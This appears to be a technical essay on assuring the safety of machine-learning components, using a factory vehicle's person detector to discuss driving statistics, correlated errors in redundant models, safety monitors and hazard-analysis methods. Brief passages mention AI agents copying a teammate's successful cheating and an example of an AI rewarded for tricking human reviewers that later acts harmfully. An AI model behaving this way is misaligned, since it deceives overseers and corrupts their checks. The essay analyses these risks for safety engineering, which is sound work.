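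A learned model will almost never meet the first condition, because no two factories produce the same images. The second condition may be even harder to meet. If the vehicle misses a person who then steps aside, it records nothing unusual, so a "failure-free" history could contain thousands of misses. Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) cover proven in use and field testing in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, their review of safety arguments for autonomous vehicles and the faults they have seen in them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at SIL 4, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

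Driverless taxis now provide by far the most operating experience. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) gives the second reduction as 55 crashes, which implies about three serious crashes instead of about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but an error in the estimate for human drivers could explain part of it.

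The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Together, these results strongly support the claim that the whole vehicle, averaged over the software versions of the period, crashed less often than human drivers in those cities.

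These data support much weaker claims about very low rates. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles support a claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about one per 35 million miles. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, that limit is roughly 400 FIT, or 40 times the ASIL D budget for random hardware faults. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo because it counts crashes regardless of fault. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, found that the automated vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle. For fatal crashes, even zero over the same distance would support only a rate below one per 90 million miles, and Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

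There is much less safety evidence for a new city. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its vehicles had driven in Atlanta. Even average drivers would have about a 30 percent chance of having no such crashes over that distance, so a record of none would not establish that the vehicles are safer than human drivers there. Results can also vary between cities. According to Clubic, the IIHS study found a crash rate 4 percent higher than that of human drivers in Austin, despite the large reduction overall. Such a small difference could be chance, but nobody could have predicted the Austin result from the average. Quartz (2026) reports that the vehicles drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

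These figures measure outcomes after the rest of the vehicle and other road users had compensated for the networks' errors, not how often the networks made errors. A manufacturer that put the same networks into a factory vehicle could not assume the same crash rate. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, judged that evidence from trials and experience was unlikely to be enough by itself, especially once security threats are considered. The seven years of driving since then have made the evidence much stronger for ordinary crashes in familiar cities, but their objection remains.

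### Two detectors instead of one

Engineers who can't make one part reliable enough usually add another. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the other. The probability that both miss is

0.1 × 10⁻³ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 10⁻⁴,

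or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. The first term accounts for nearly all of it. A third detector with the same weakness would bring almost no improvement.

Two systems can fail from a shared cause even if they have no parts in common. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are intrinsically harder than others, so two programs can fail together even if they were developed separately. Suppose that one encounter in 100 is difficult, perhaps because a rack hides most of the person. Each detector misses one in ten of the difficult cases and none of the easy ones, so each misses one person in 1,000 overall. If their misses are independent within the difficult cases, both detectors fail in one difficult case in 100. Overall, they miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters, as if a tenth of each detector's misses had a common cause.

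Experiments on ordinary software found the same pattern. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known one, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Each version failed on average on seven inputs in 10,000, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Testing can easily miss this dependence in more reliable systems. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with two failing together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, more than 300 times too low.

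Modest claims about redundancy are easier to check. To show that the second detector misses fewer than a tenth of the people the first one misses, testers can apply the 3/*p* rule to the first detector's misses alone. They need about 30 people whom the first detector missed, and the second must have detected all of them. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, that takes about 30,000 encounters, or 1,500 hours for one vehicle. To support the full claim of one miss in a million, they would need about 3,000 such people and 3 million encounters. The fleet could record 3 million encounters in about 11 days, but someone would have to establish independently whether a person was present each time.

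Using different kinds of sensor should remove some shared causes of failure. Low sun that blinds a camera has little effect on a radar, but a pallet that hides a worker from the camera may also hide the worker from a laser scanner. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues note that safety engineers would normally use diversity and several layers of defence to reduce the trust they place in each component, but in 2019 these researchers did not know whether this was practicable for machine learning.

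### How often different models make the same mistakes

Different language models often make the same errors, which is discouraging for redundancy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

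Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for redundancy, because an engineer would naturally choose the two best models available. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

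*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, shows how correlated errors affect a majority vote. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but a majority vote can't identify which one. Part of the loss must come from letting weaker models outvote the best one, so correlated errors may not account for all of it.

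The engineer can't use these percentages directly in the calculation for two detectors, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two detectors that both miss a person always give the same wrong answer, so the engineer needs to know how often both miss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure. Among the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

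*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlation directly. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. For two detectors that each miss with probability *p*, a correlation of *r* between their misses gives a joint miss probability of

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*).

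With *p* at one in 1,000 and *r* at 0.77, the two detectors would jointly miss almost eight people in 10,000, so the second would catch less than a quarter of the first one's misses. The figure is only an indication of how little a second model might add, because errors in forecasts are not the same as missed people and all of these measurements are from language models. A team that uses two person detectors needs to measure their joint misses on its own pictures.

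Models that work together could also pass errors to one another. Suppose a team of AI agents shares a task, and each agent rarely cheats when working alone but tends to copy a teammate whose cheating has succeeded. One agent's cheating could then spread through the whole team.

An engineer who tested each of these agents alone would measure a low failure rate and might multiply the rates together, but the result would be badly wrong because the agents' failures are not independent. In hardware, engineers can limit such dependence by giving redundant computers separate cases and power supplies. The nearest equivalent for agents would be to keep each one from seeing the others' work until it has finished its own. That suits agents whose job is to check one another, but it defeats the purpose of a team that has to cooperate.

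### Monitors that limit what a model can do

A conventional monitor can reduce the need to trust the model by enforcing a safety envelope, a set of limits within which the system can still avoid harm. In a simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, and the monitor switches to a simpler, trusted controller when the system approaches the edge of the envelope.

For the factory vehicle, the monitor could use a laser scanner that measures the distance *d* to the nearest object, whatever the object is. If the vehicle moves at speed *v*, takes a time *τ* to react and brakes with deceleration *a*, it can stop in time as long as

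*vτ* + *v*² / (2*a*) < *d*.

At 1.5 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the machine needs about 1.4 metres to stop. The monitor applies the brakes before the distance to an obstacle falls that low. Engineers can write a complete specification of this behaviour and test the program against it. They can also analyse the scanner and brakes with FMEA and failure rates, as they would on any other machine.

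In the fault tree, a collision then requires the network to miss a person AND the monitor to fail. At 2 × 10⁻⁴ misses an hour and 5,000 hours a year, one vehicle needs the monitor about once a year, so the on-demand column of the SIL table now applies. A SIL 3 monitor fails at most once in 1,000 demands, which reduces the combined rate from 200,000 FIT to 200. If the network misses people ten times as often as the tests suggested, the combined rate is 2,000 FIT. Engineers who don't trust the test figure at all can assume that the network misses everyone and rely on the monitor alone.

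Multiplying the two figures again assumes independence, which difficult inputs could undermine. A very simple monitor can avoid this problem. Suppose engineers are 99.9 percent sure that its program contains no design fault. A program without such a fault will not fail on any input, however difficult that input is for the network. Engineers can therefore multiply the network's miss rate by the 0.1 percent chance that the program has such a fault, and treat hardware failures separately. Littlewood and Strigini saw advantages in this kind of evidence for systems with two unlike channels. Nobody could make the same argument about a second neural network, because everyone expects it to make some errors.

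The monitor can respond only to hazards that its sensors detect. Many laser scanners sweep a single horizontal plane, so one at ankle height may miss a load that hangs over the vehicle's path. The monitor also needs a safe action to trigger. The factory vehicle can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

The main difficulty arises when unnecessary stops are dangerous. A factory vehicle can stop for every object and lose only a few seconds. A car that braked hard for every plastic bag at 50 kilometres an hour might be hit from behind. Its monitor therefore has to distinguish a bag from a child, which is the task the designers needed a neural network for.

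*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a design for automated cars with a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer, which normally uses machine learning, proposes a path. The checker allows or rejects it, and the fallback brings the car to a state of minimal risk. The checker's inputs include the tracked objects around the car. If those tracks come from the same network that guides the doer, and the network misses a person, that person will also be missing from the checker's inputs, and the checker will allow a path straight through them.

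Salako and Muhammad treat the checker as a classifier that can miss dangers and raise false alarms, so its error rates need the same kind of testing as the network's. In their illustrative log, a checker makes 50,000 decisions with two misses and two false alarms. If the decisions are independent, the usual statistical rule supports only the claim that the checker misses fewer than one in about 8,000 decisions, at 95 percent confidence. A log that records four failures without separating misses from false alarms supports an even weaker claim. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

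It can also be hard to tell whether the checker was right. If it brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

Another kind of monitor, an out-of-distribution detector, compares each picture with the training data and intervenes if the picture looks too different. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) includes one in a fault tree, with a branch for the case in which the braking classifier misses a danger and the detector fails to override it. This is a good use of fault trees, but the detector's probability of failure has to be estimated from cases that the classifier missed. If the classifier misses a crouching worker in normal lighting, for example, the picture may be similar enough to the training data that the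 detector doesn't intervene.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the UK's defence research laboratory, divide a monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the factory vehicle, an environmental guard could stop work when the lighting is too poor, and a health guard could detect a dead camera, but neither would detect the worker. A behaviour guard would help only if it had its own way of detecting that something was there.

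Some developers use one language model to check another, but the two models can make the same errors. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. When both models made the same mistake, the judge marked the wrong answer as correct. The researchers recommend measuring each judge's errors against known answers, separately for each model it judges.

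## Finding hazards with HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

A monitor protects only against hazards that someone has identified. HAZOP, FMEA and STPA are methods for identifying hazards, and several groups have tried these methods on systems with learned components.

Engineers can reuse a method's procedure, its content, or both. The procedure is the steps and forms, including guide words, worksheets with columns for causes and effects, and diagrams that show who controls what. The content is what earlier engineers have learned and written down, such as the ways a relay can fail, measured failure rates, and checklists from similar machines. A railway engineer starting an FMEA of a signalling circuit has both, but someone starting one on a neural network may have little beyond the procedure.

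### One missed worker, three methods

The table shows one illustrative row from each method for the person detector in the factory vehicle.

| | HAZOP | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The function "report people ahead" | The neural network, as a single part | The command "keep the brakes on" |
| Prompt | Guide word "no" | Failure mode "misses a person" | Command stops too soon |
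| What goes wrong | The vehicle does not report a worker who is there | The network marks nobody in a picture of a worker | The software releases the brakes while the worker is still in front |
| Cause | The worker is crouching, or a rack hides them | The training pictures contain few crouching people | The vehicle stops, the worker crouches, and the software takes "no person marked" to mean "path clear" |
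| Effect | The vehicle drives on and may hit the worker | The software gets no warning and never brakes | A stationary vehicle starts moving towards the worker |
| Action | Collect pictures of crouching and half-hidden workers | Add a laser scanner that can stop the vehicle by itself | Keep the brakes on until the scanner also shows a clear path |

The HAZOP team can add rows quickly by changing the guide word, but its members have to think of the causes themselves. If nobody mentions crouching as a cause, the row will still list a missed worker, but the test pictures may show only people standing.

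FMEA is good at showing when a single error is enough to cause an accident. The analyst traces the failure to detect a person from the network through the software to the brakes and finds nothing that would correct it, which is a clear reason to add the scanner. The accident in the STPA row happens after the vehicle has stopped safely, so an analyst who pictures a moving vehicle could easily overlook it.

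That accident can happen without a model error if the worker bends down so close to the vehicle that the camera can't see them. The network correctly detects no person in the picture, the software follows its rule, and the vehicle moves off. STPA leads to this case because the analyst asks when releasing the brakes would be unsafe, whatever the reason. The resulting requirement also protects against causes that nobody has listed.

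None of the three methods shows how often the network misses people, or which postures besides crouching it detects poorly. Crouching appears in all three rows only because the analyst already knew about it.

### HAZOP with new guide words

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues tried an extended HAZOP on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. They analysed it at three levels: the whole system, the machine learning lifecycle (from collecting data to deploying the model) and the inside of the model.

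At the system level, ordinary HAZOP worked almost unchanged and required no knowledge of the network's parameters. Qi and colleagues applied the guide word "no" to the flow of data from the camera and found that the vehicle would take no action, so the current could push it off course. They suggested a backup acoustic guidance system, a route planned in advance, and a rule to keep a safe distance when uncertain.

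The lower levels needed new guide words and new meanings for old ones. "Less", which originally meant too little of a substance, now meant too little data. Qi and colleagues also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has changed the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label part of the data). At the lifecycle level, for example, they traced low accuracy to people labelling pictures wrongly. They call low accuracy a latent hazard because it does no harm until a vehicle acts on a wrong output. These rows largely overlap with Pereira and Thomas's 22 entries.

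The rows for the inside of the model are the least useful. In one, too few layers cause imprecise feature extraction, which leads to wrong outputs, and the remedy is to add more layers. A machine learning engineer would already know that, and it doesn't help predict which docks the vehicle will miss or in what kind of water. Qi and colleagues assume that hazards are easier to mitigate at the higher levels, so a team can stop before the inner level if it has already dealt with all the hazards, which seems sensible.

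Qi and colleagues also tried to connect the levels by matching guide words. "No localisation" at the lifecycle level and "no action" at the system level share the guide word "no", so the analyst should check whether one causes the other. They acknowledge that this works only if the experts choose the same words. They sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that attaches probabilities to causes and effects, as another way to connect the levels, but its probabilities are illustrative and they regard its practical use as an open problem.

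*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) analyses a vehicle much like the one in the worked rows. It is a small flatbed that carries materials between machines, and an AI makes all its steering and speed decisions using cameras and laser scanning. Chambers works in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, but the presentation does not necessarily reflect HSE policy.

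The excerpt from the HAZOP worksheet has five rows, each with a new guide word: "misinterpretation", "bias amplification", "overconfidence", "drift" and "generalisation failure". Under "misinterpretation", the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space, and under "bias amplification", it is poor at detecting dark objects. Both are useful findings because they are specific enough to test right away.

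Some of these guide words, though, name a specific cause of failure. "Generalisation failure", for example, means poor performance on things unlike the training data, so a team that uses it will tend to find problems it already knew machine learning had. Neutral guide words such as "no" and "late" make a team think about what could happen, and in the worked row "no" was enough to find the case of the missed worker.

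The new guide words in the two studies also have nothing in common. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) explains that there is no systematic way to adapt guide words to a new field, so the choice depends on the expertise of whoever sets up the study. It also warns that the number of deviations can become very large. The underwater study had 11 nodes, the functions or steps that the team examines one by one. With ten guide words and three attributes for each node, a team would have 330 combinations to discuss.

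### FMEA of models, data and agents

Chambers also filled in an FMEA worksheet with scores for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which engineers use to decide what to fix first.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system misinterprets its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
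| Contaminated training data | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Planning algorithm fails to decide what to do | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Attack on the sensor input | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The first row resembles the case of the crouching worker. It lists "unusual object poses" among the causes and failing to detect a human in the vehicle's path among the effects. Chambers recommends detecting anomalies in the sensor data and testing the vehicle in a wider range of conditions.

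The ranking is much less reliable than the rows. If the occurrence score for the vision system were 3 instead of 5, its total would fall to 189 and contaminated data would rank first. An engineer scoring a brake valve can check the score against service records, but Chambers gives no such data for the vision system, and its error rate would depend on the factory anyway.

The same problem appears in Chambers's layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each safeguard fails. In one scenario, gradual changes in the conditions lead to a navigation error once in ten years, and four safeguards stand between the error and a collision. The result is

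0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ collisions a year,

which is ten times better than the target of 10⁻⁵. The first safeguard is an anomaly detector, and Chambers notes that it could fail together with the main AI if both had trained on similar data. If it missed everything that the main AI got wrong, its factor would rise from 0.1 to 1 and the whole margin would disappear. Chambers concludes that engineers cannot assume the layers are independent, yet the multiplication assumes just that.

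Chambers's case study shows that an engineer can complete the worksheets for this kind of vehicle. Chambers considers it practical evidence for the adapted methods, but the worksheets are conceptual and leave out hardware faults. Chambers also doesn't report using a team, comparing the methods with others or checking the results against a working vehicle.

*Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter, Chan and colleagues, Journal of System Safety, 2023) proposes applying FMEA earlier, to the training data. Before anyone collects data, the analyst lists the features it should contain and asks what the model would do if each were missing or wrong. For the factory vehicle, the list would include "posture", and one failure mode would be "too few crouching people", which would cause the network to miss crouching workers. The problem is easy to fix at that stage because the team can still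 plan to photograph people crouching near the pallets.

Carter and colleagues, for example, use CV-HAZOP, a computer vision checklist with 1,469 entries that link errors in the vision process to their consequences and risks. Engineers could compare a data set with the checklist, fill the gaps with synthetic pictures or protect against them elsewhere in the system, and report any remaining gaps to the certification authority. This is perhaps the most promising use of FMEA on a learned component, because the checklist might include a condition that the team had forgotten. Carter and colleagues published it as a proposal to start a discussion, and it still has no failure rates.

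A related approach treats model development as a production line. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies process FMEA, the version for production steps, to machine learning pipelines in safety-critical applications (cited in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, 2026).

For language models and agents, FMEA is at an earlier stage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates the method with an AI system that is rewarded in training for tricking human reviewers and later takes harmful actions on its own. It rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "low but non-zero", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion and so can't be used to rank this failure against others. The entry usefully describes a possible danger, but an engineer would need other evidence to judge how likely it is.

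*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that covers data, models, tools, people, attackers and governance, and connects each failure mode with its causes, warning signs and controls. Agents add failures in planning and action, and groups of agents also add communication failures and collective behaviour that no single agent would show.

Many of its entries concern the parts around the model, such as a tool timing out, a supplier changing its data format, or nobody knowing whom to alert when something goes wrong. FMEA should handle these well because each has a fairly definite effect on the next step. An entry such as "hallucination", in which a language model states something false as if it were true, is harder to use because the analyst still doesn't know which requests will produce one.

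### STPA on medical, creative and language systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe the most detailed of these trials. They applied STPA to three systems:

- a Dutch system that uses linear regression to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies
- a Canadian system that learns by reinforcement how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes
- text-to-image models, which artists use to make storyboards for videos

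The lead author carried out all three analyses. For the sepsis system, she held a preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin system, she met two reinforcement learning researchers monthly for eight months. For the image models, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15. She then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and her co-authors reviewed the results.

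The step of identifying unsafe control actions needed very little change. For example, an insulin pump that fails to release a necessary dose fits the first of the four standard types. Rismani and colleagues also found unsafe decisions by people, such as a developer setting an image filter's threshold so badly that harmful pictures get through. One possible reason is that the analyst responsible for the safety requirements had no time to review the data before launch.

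The sepsis system shows what STPA can add to a test of the model. An audit might find the model's accuracy acceptable, but a doctor who misreads an alert or trusts it too much could still misdiagnose a baby. The control diagram also depends on hospital policy, because the alert system only informs doctors if they are free to ignore it, but in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on its alerts.

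Rismani and colleagues made larger changes elsewhere. They widened the list of losses to include privacy, creativity and diversity. They drew each system's boundaries around the work of developing and using the model, because developers can choose the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns from them. They also added scenarios in which retraining or wider use changes what a model can do faster than its safeguards change. An analyst of the factory vehicle could use these scenarios directly, for example by asking what happens if a new version of the network misses people the old one detected.

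The group had earlier compared FMEA with STPA on text-to-image models and preferred STPA, which they found more structured and better at dealing with the organisation around the model. This is the closest these trials come to a direct comparison, but it is weak evidence because the same researchers went on to develop their own version of STPA, and Dobbe had already argued for this approach. They also tried their guideline with students on a graduate course and revised it based on the feedback.

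Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that control and feedback poorly describe people making a decision together, and that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions. They recommend that several different analysts do the work and compare their lists.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* also uses STPA to look for hazards beyond the model. These include clinicians relying too heavily on the system or wrongly ignoring it. Either can harm a patient even when the software works as designed. The first safety constraint reverses the first of these hazards by stating that clinicians must not rely too heavily on the system. Designers still have to work out how to achieve that, and the later steps of STPA should help.

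Researchers have also started to use STPA on language models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied all four stages of the method to an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company, to look for causes that a safety case might have missed. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), researchers applied STPA to their own tool, which uses a language model to help engineers analyse hazards. They examined the commands that pass between the model, the software that checks its answers and the engineer on call. They found that the tool could call the model without logging the call, mix results from different versions of the model, and email a report that still contained unresolved errors.

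Testing the language model alone would have found none of these problems, and each led to a safety constraint that engineers can implement in ordinary software. The trial is good evidence that STPA can find faults in the system around a language model, but it provides much less evidence about whether STPA can find the subjects on which the model itself will give a bad analysis.

### What the trials support

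The trials support reusing the procedure. Analysts completed HAZOP, FMEA and STPA on machines, medical systems, image models and a language model tool, and most found at least some hazards specific enough to act on. Jia's thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), similarly concluded from three clinical case studies that engineers can use established safety methods while designing machine learning systems. Jia co-authored the 2019 York paper and Habli supervised the thesis, so it is not an independent test of the York group's position.

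Support for reusing the content is much weaker. The most general prompts carried over, including "no", "less" and STPA's four types of unsafe action. So did familiar hardware failures, such as a camera that sends no data. For the learned parts, the analysts had to write the failure modes themselves and either estimate failure rates or leave them out. The main exception, CV-HAZOP, applies only to computer vision.

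Even the studies that support the procedure warrant considerable caution, because the researchers were evaluating their own work. Qi and colleagues, Chambers, and Rismani and colleagues each tested a method they had adapted themselves, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports an analysis of a tool by the team that built it. Silva Neto and colleagues found the same pattern in the wider literature up to 2022, where researchers who try out their own safety methods typically report positive results. Their review names only six exceptions, compared with dozens of favourable studies.

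These case studies also can't show how many hazards the analysts missed. Outside AI, *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* compared two methods by giving them to separate groups with the same facilitators. None of these AI trials made a similar comparison.

### The missing list of AI failure modes

The lack of content affects FMEA most, because FMEA starts from a list of failure modes. EN 50129 helps analysts draw up this list for railway hardware. Its new edition, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), has a mandatory annex of about 19 pages on identifying the failure modes of hardware components. The edition's summary of the main changes since 2018 mentions tests, tools and cybersecurity, but not AI.

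AI has no agreed equivalent. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) refers to one scheme that classifies AI system failures and another that organises AI risks by cause. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* uses different categories again. Two teams analysing the same network could therefore produce worksheets that nobody could compare.

Silva Neto and colleagues want a catalogue that would list memory faults, such as lost connections, alongside development mistakes, such as an inadequate data set. An analyst can't tell from either what the detector will do, so the catalogue would be easier to use if it started from the outputs that the rest of the system receives. The table compares an illustrative entry of this kind with one for a resistor.

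| Part of the entry | Resistor | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Breaks the circuit | Does not mark a person who is in view |
| Possible causes | Overheating, vibration | Too few training examples, wrong labels, a flipped bit |
| Conditions that matter | Temperature, load | Posture, clothing, lighting, objects in the way |
| Effect on the next part | No current | The control software receives no warning |
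| How to detect it | Measure the voltage | Compare the output with a laser scanner |
| Rate | Measured over many units | Measured for one version of the network in one place |

For a person detector, the first line of the table has few possible values, and engineers could probably agree on them fairly quickly. The detector can miss a person, report one who isn't there, put a person in the wrong place, respond too late, or lose and find the same person from one image to the next. Listing the conditions is much harder, because no list of postures, clothes and lighting will ever be complete. The 1,469 entries in CV-HAZOP give an idea of how long such a list can get. For a language model that can write anything, even the list of possible wrong outputs is open-ended unless the engineers first specify the task.

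People could build the list by following an example from radiotherapy. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a database that combines failure modes from several FMEA studies and lets users submit new ones. Professionals in several countries found it easy to use, but its creators have not yet tested whether it improves risk analysis. Language models might also suggest entries. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers each used a language model to look for failure modes that earlier studies of a radiotherapy tool had missed. People would still have to check these suggestions, because a model can produce a failure that cannot happen or repeat an existing entry under another name.

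The factory vehicle's manufacturer could take "does not mark a person who is in view" from a shared list, along with crouching as a condition to test. It would still have to measure the rate in the last line of the table itself.

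## Integrity levels and rules for verifying software

For ordinary software, regulators accept evidence of rigorous development in place of a measured failure rate. If this also worked for neural networks, the factory vehicle's manufacturer would not have to measure how often the network fails to detect people.

### From a level to a list of methods

ISO 26262 has tables showing how strongly it recommends each software method at each ASIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* reproduces the table on handling errors. One entry is graceful degradation, in which a system gives up less important functions to keep the vital ones running. The standard recommends it at ASIL A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. The standard makes no recommendation on independent parallel redundancy at A or B, but recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

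According to Genorma's *EN 61508-3:2010* (2010), the edition of IEC 61508 now in force similarly grades its techniques by the "systematic capability" that the software needs. Systematic capability is the degree of confidence that a part has few enough systematic faults for a given SIL.

Three verification methods matter most for learned models. Requirements tracing links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, which exposes missing features and code that no requirement calls for. In a code review, other engineers read the program to look for mistakes. Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests run.

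DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires more coverage at higher design assurance levels (DALs). Suppose the factory vehicle's program contains the rule "if the network reports a person OR the scanner reports an obstacle, brake".

| Level | What the tests must cover | Tests needed for this rule |
|---|---|---|
| DAL C | Every statement | One in which the vehicle brakes |
| DAL B | Also every outcome of every decision | One in which it brakes and one in which it doesn't |
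| DAL A | Also each condition changing the outcome by itself | Person only, obstacle only, and neither |

The DAL A requirement is called modified condition/decision coverage, and IEC 61508 also includes it. A gap in coverage shows engineers what they haven't tested, but full coverage does not prove that a program is correct.

### Does rigour make a learned model safer?

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, call the inference behind these rules the safety assurance principle. According to this principle, engineers can reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level by developing the software with enough rigour. They point out that the principle does not require measuring the error rate.

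Verification rules plausibly reduce mistakes in ordinary code. A programmer who uses one variable name for two purposes may later confuse them, so a rule against doing so prevents some mistakes. Reviews and tests find others.

Suppose the manufacturer applies every method for the highest level to the factory vehicle. Engineers can trace the requirement "detect every person within ten metres" to the network as a whole, but not to any of its parameters. Reviewers read the training program and find no errors. The tests run every line of code. The network still misses the crouching worker, because none of these methods would reveal the gap in the training pictures.

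A standard could address missed detections with a rule about training data, such as a minimum number of pictures for each posture. This would keep the old form of the standard but give it new content. Engineers would then need evidence that the new rule reduces misses, because decades of experience with code reviews does not help them decide how many pictures are enough.

Salay and Czarnecki identify two obstacles. First, a learned model usually lacks a complete specification, and its training examples are a poor substitute because they often include few dangerous cases. Second, people can't interpret most neural networks. If they could, a reviewer might notice faulty logic in a pedestrian detector even without a specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like.

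### How many methods survive

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada examined which methods in the software part of the standard fit machine learning. They counted 75 methods and assessed the 34 that apply to individual software units, assuming that ordinary programming would connect the units.

They sort the methods into three groups. Some apply directly, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box, as testing at the boundaries of the input range does. Fault injection also applies, since testers can break a network's connections or change its weights. Other methods need adapting, such as walk-throughs, in which engineers step through the code together. About 40 percent do not apply because they concern program code. For example, the rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no equivalent in a network.

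Many of the methods that apply directly are highly recommended, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so reuse works worst for the functions that most need assurance.

The longer 2018 report by Salay and Czarnecki counts 83 methods and calculates a score for how much each obstacle matters. It gives recommended methods a weight of one and highly recommended methods a weight of two, then averages the scores over the four ASILs.

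| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

The factory vehicle's network has neither a full specification nor an interpretable design. The share of methods that apply to it therefore can't exceed the lower figure in each column, which is about a quarter for verification and half for testing.

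These percentages help show where the standard depends on readable code and complete requirements, but they don't measure safety. They come from the researchers' judgement of each method, and a method can apply without achieving much. In boundary testing, for example, if the vehicle's speed limit is 1.5 metres a second, a tester tries speeds just below and just above it. The tester can run the same kind of test on the network, but won't know which pictures to choose, because nobody knows where the boundary lies between pictures in which the network detects a worker and those in which it doesn't.

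*An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommends rewriting the rules in terms of their purpose. For example, the standard could require accepted techniques for making a design clearer instead of banning repeated variable names. It could also require conventional programming for functions that engineers can specify completely, and a partial specification for the rest. A partial specification might include a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections.

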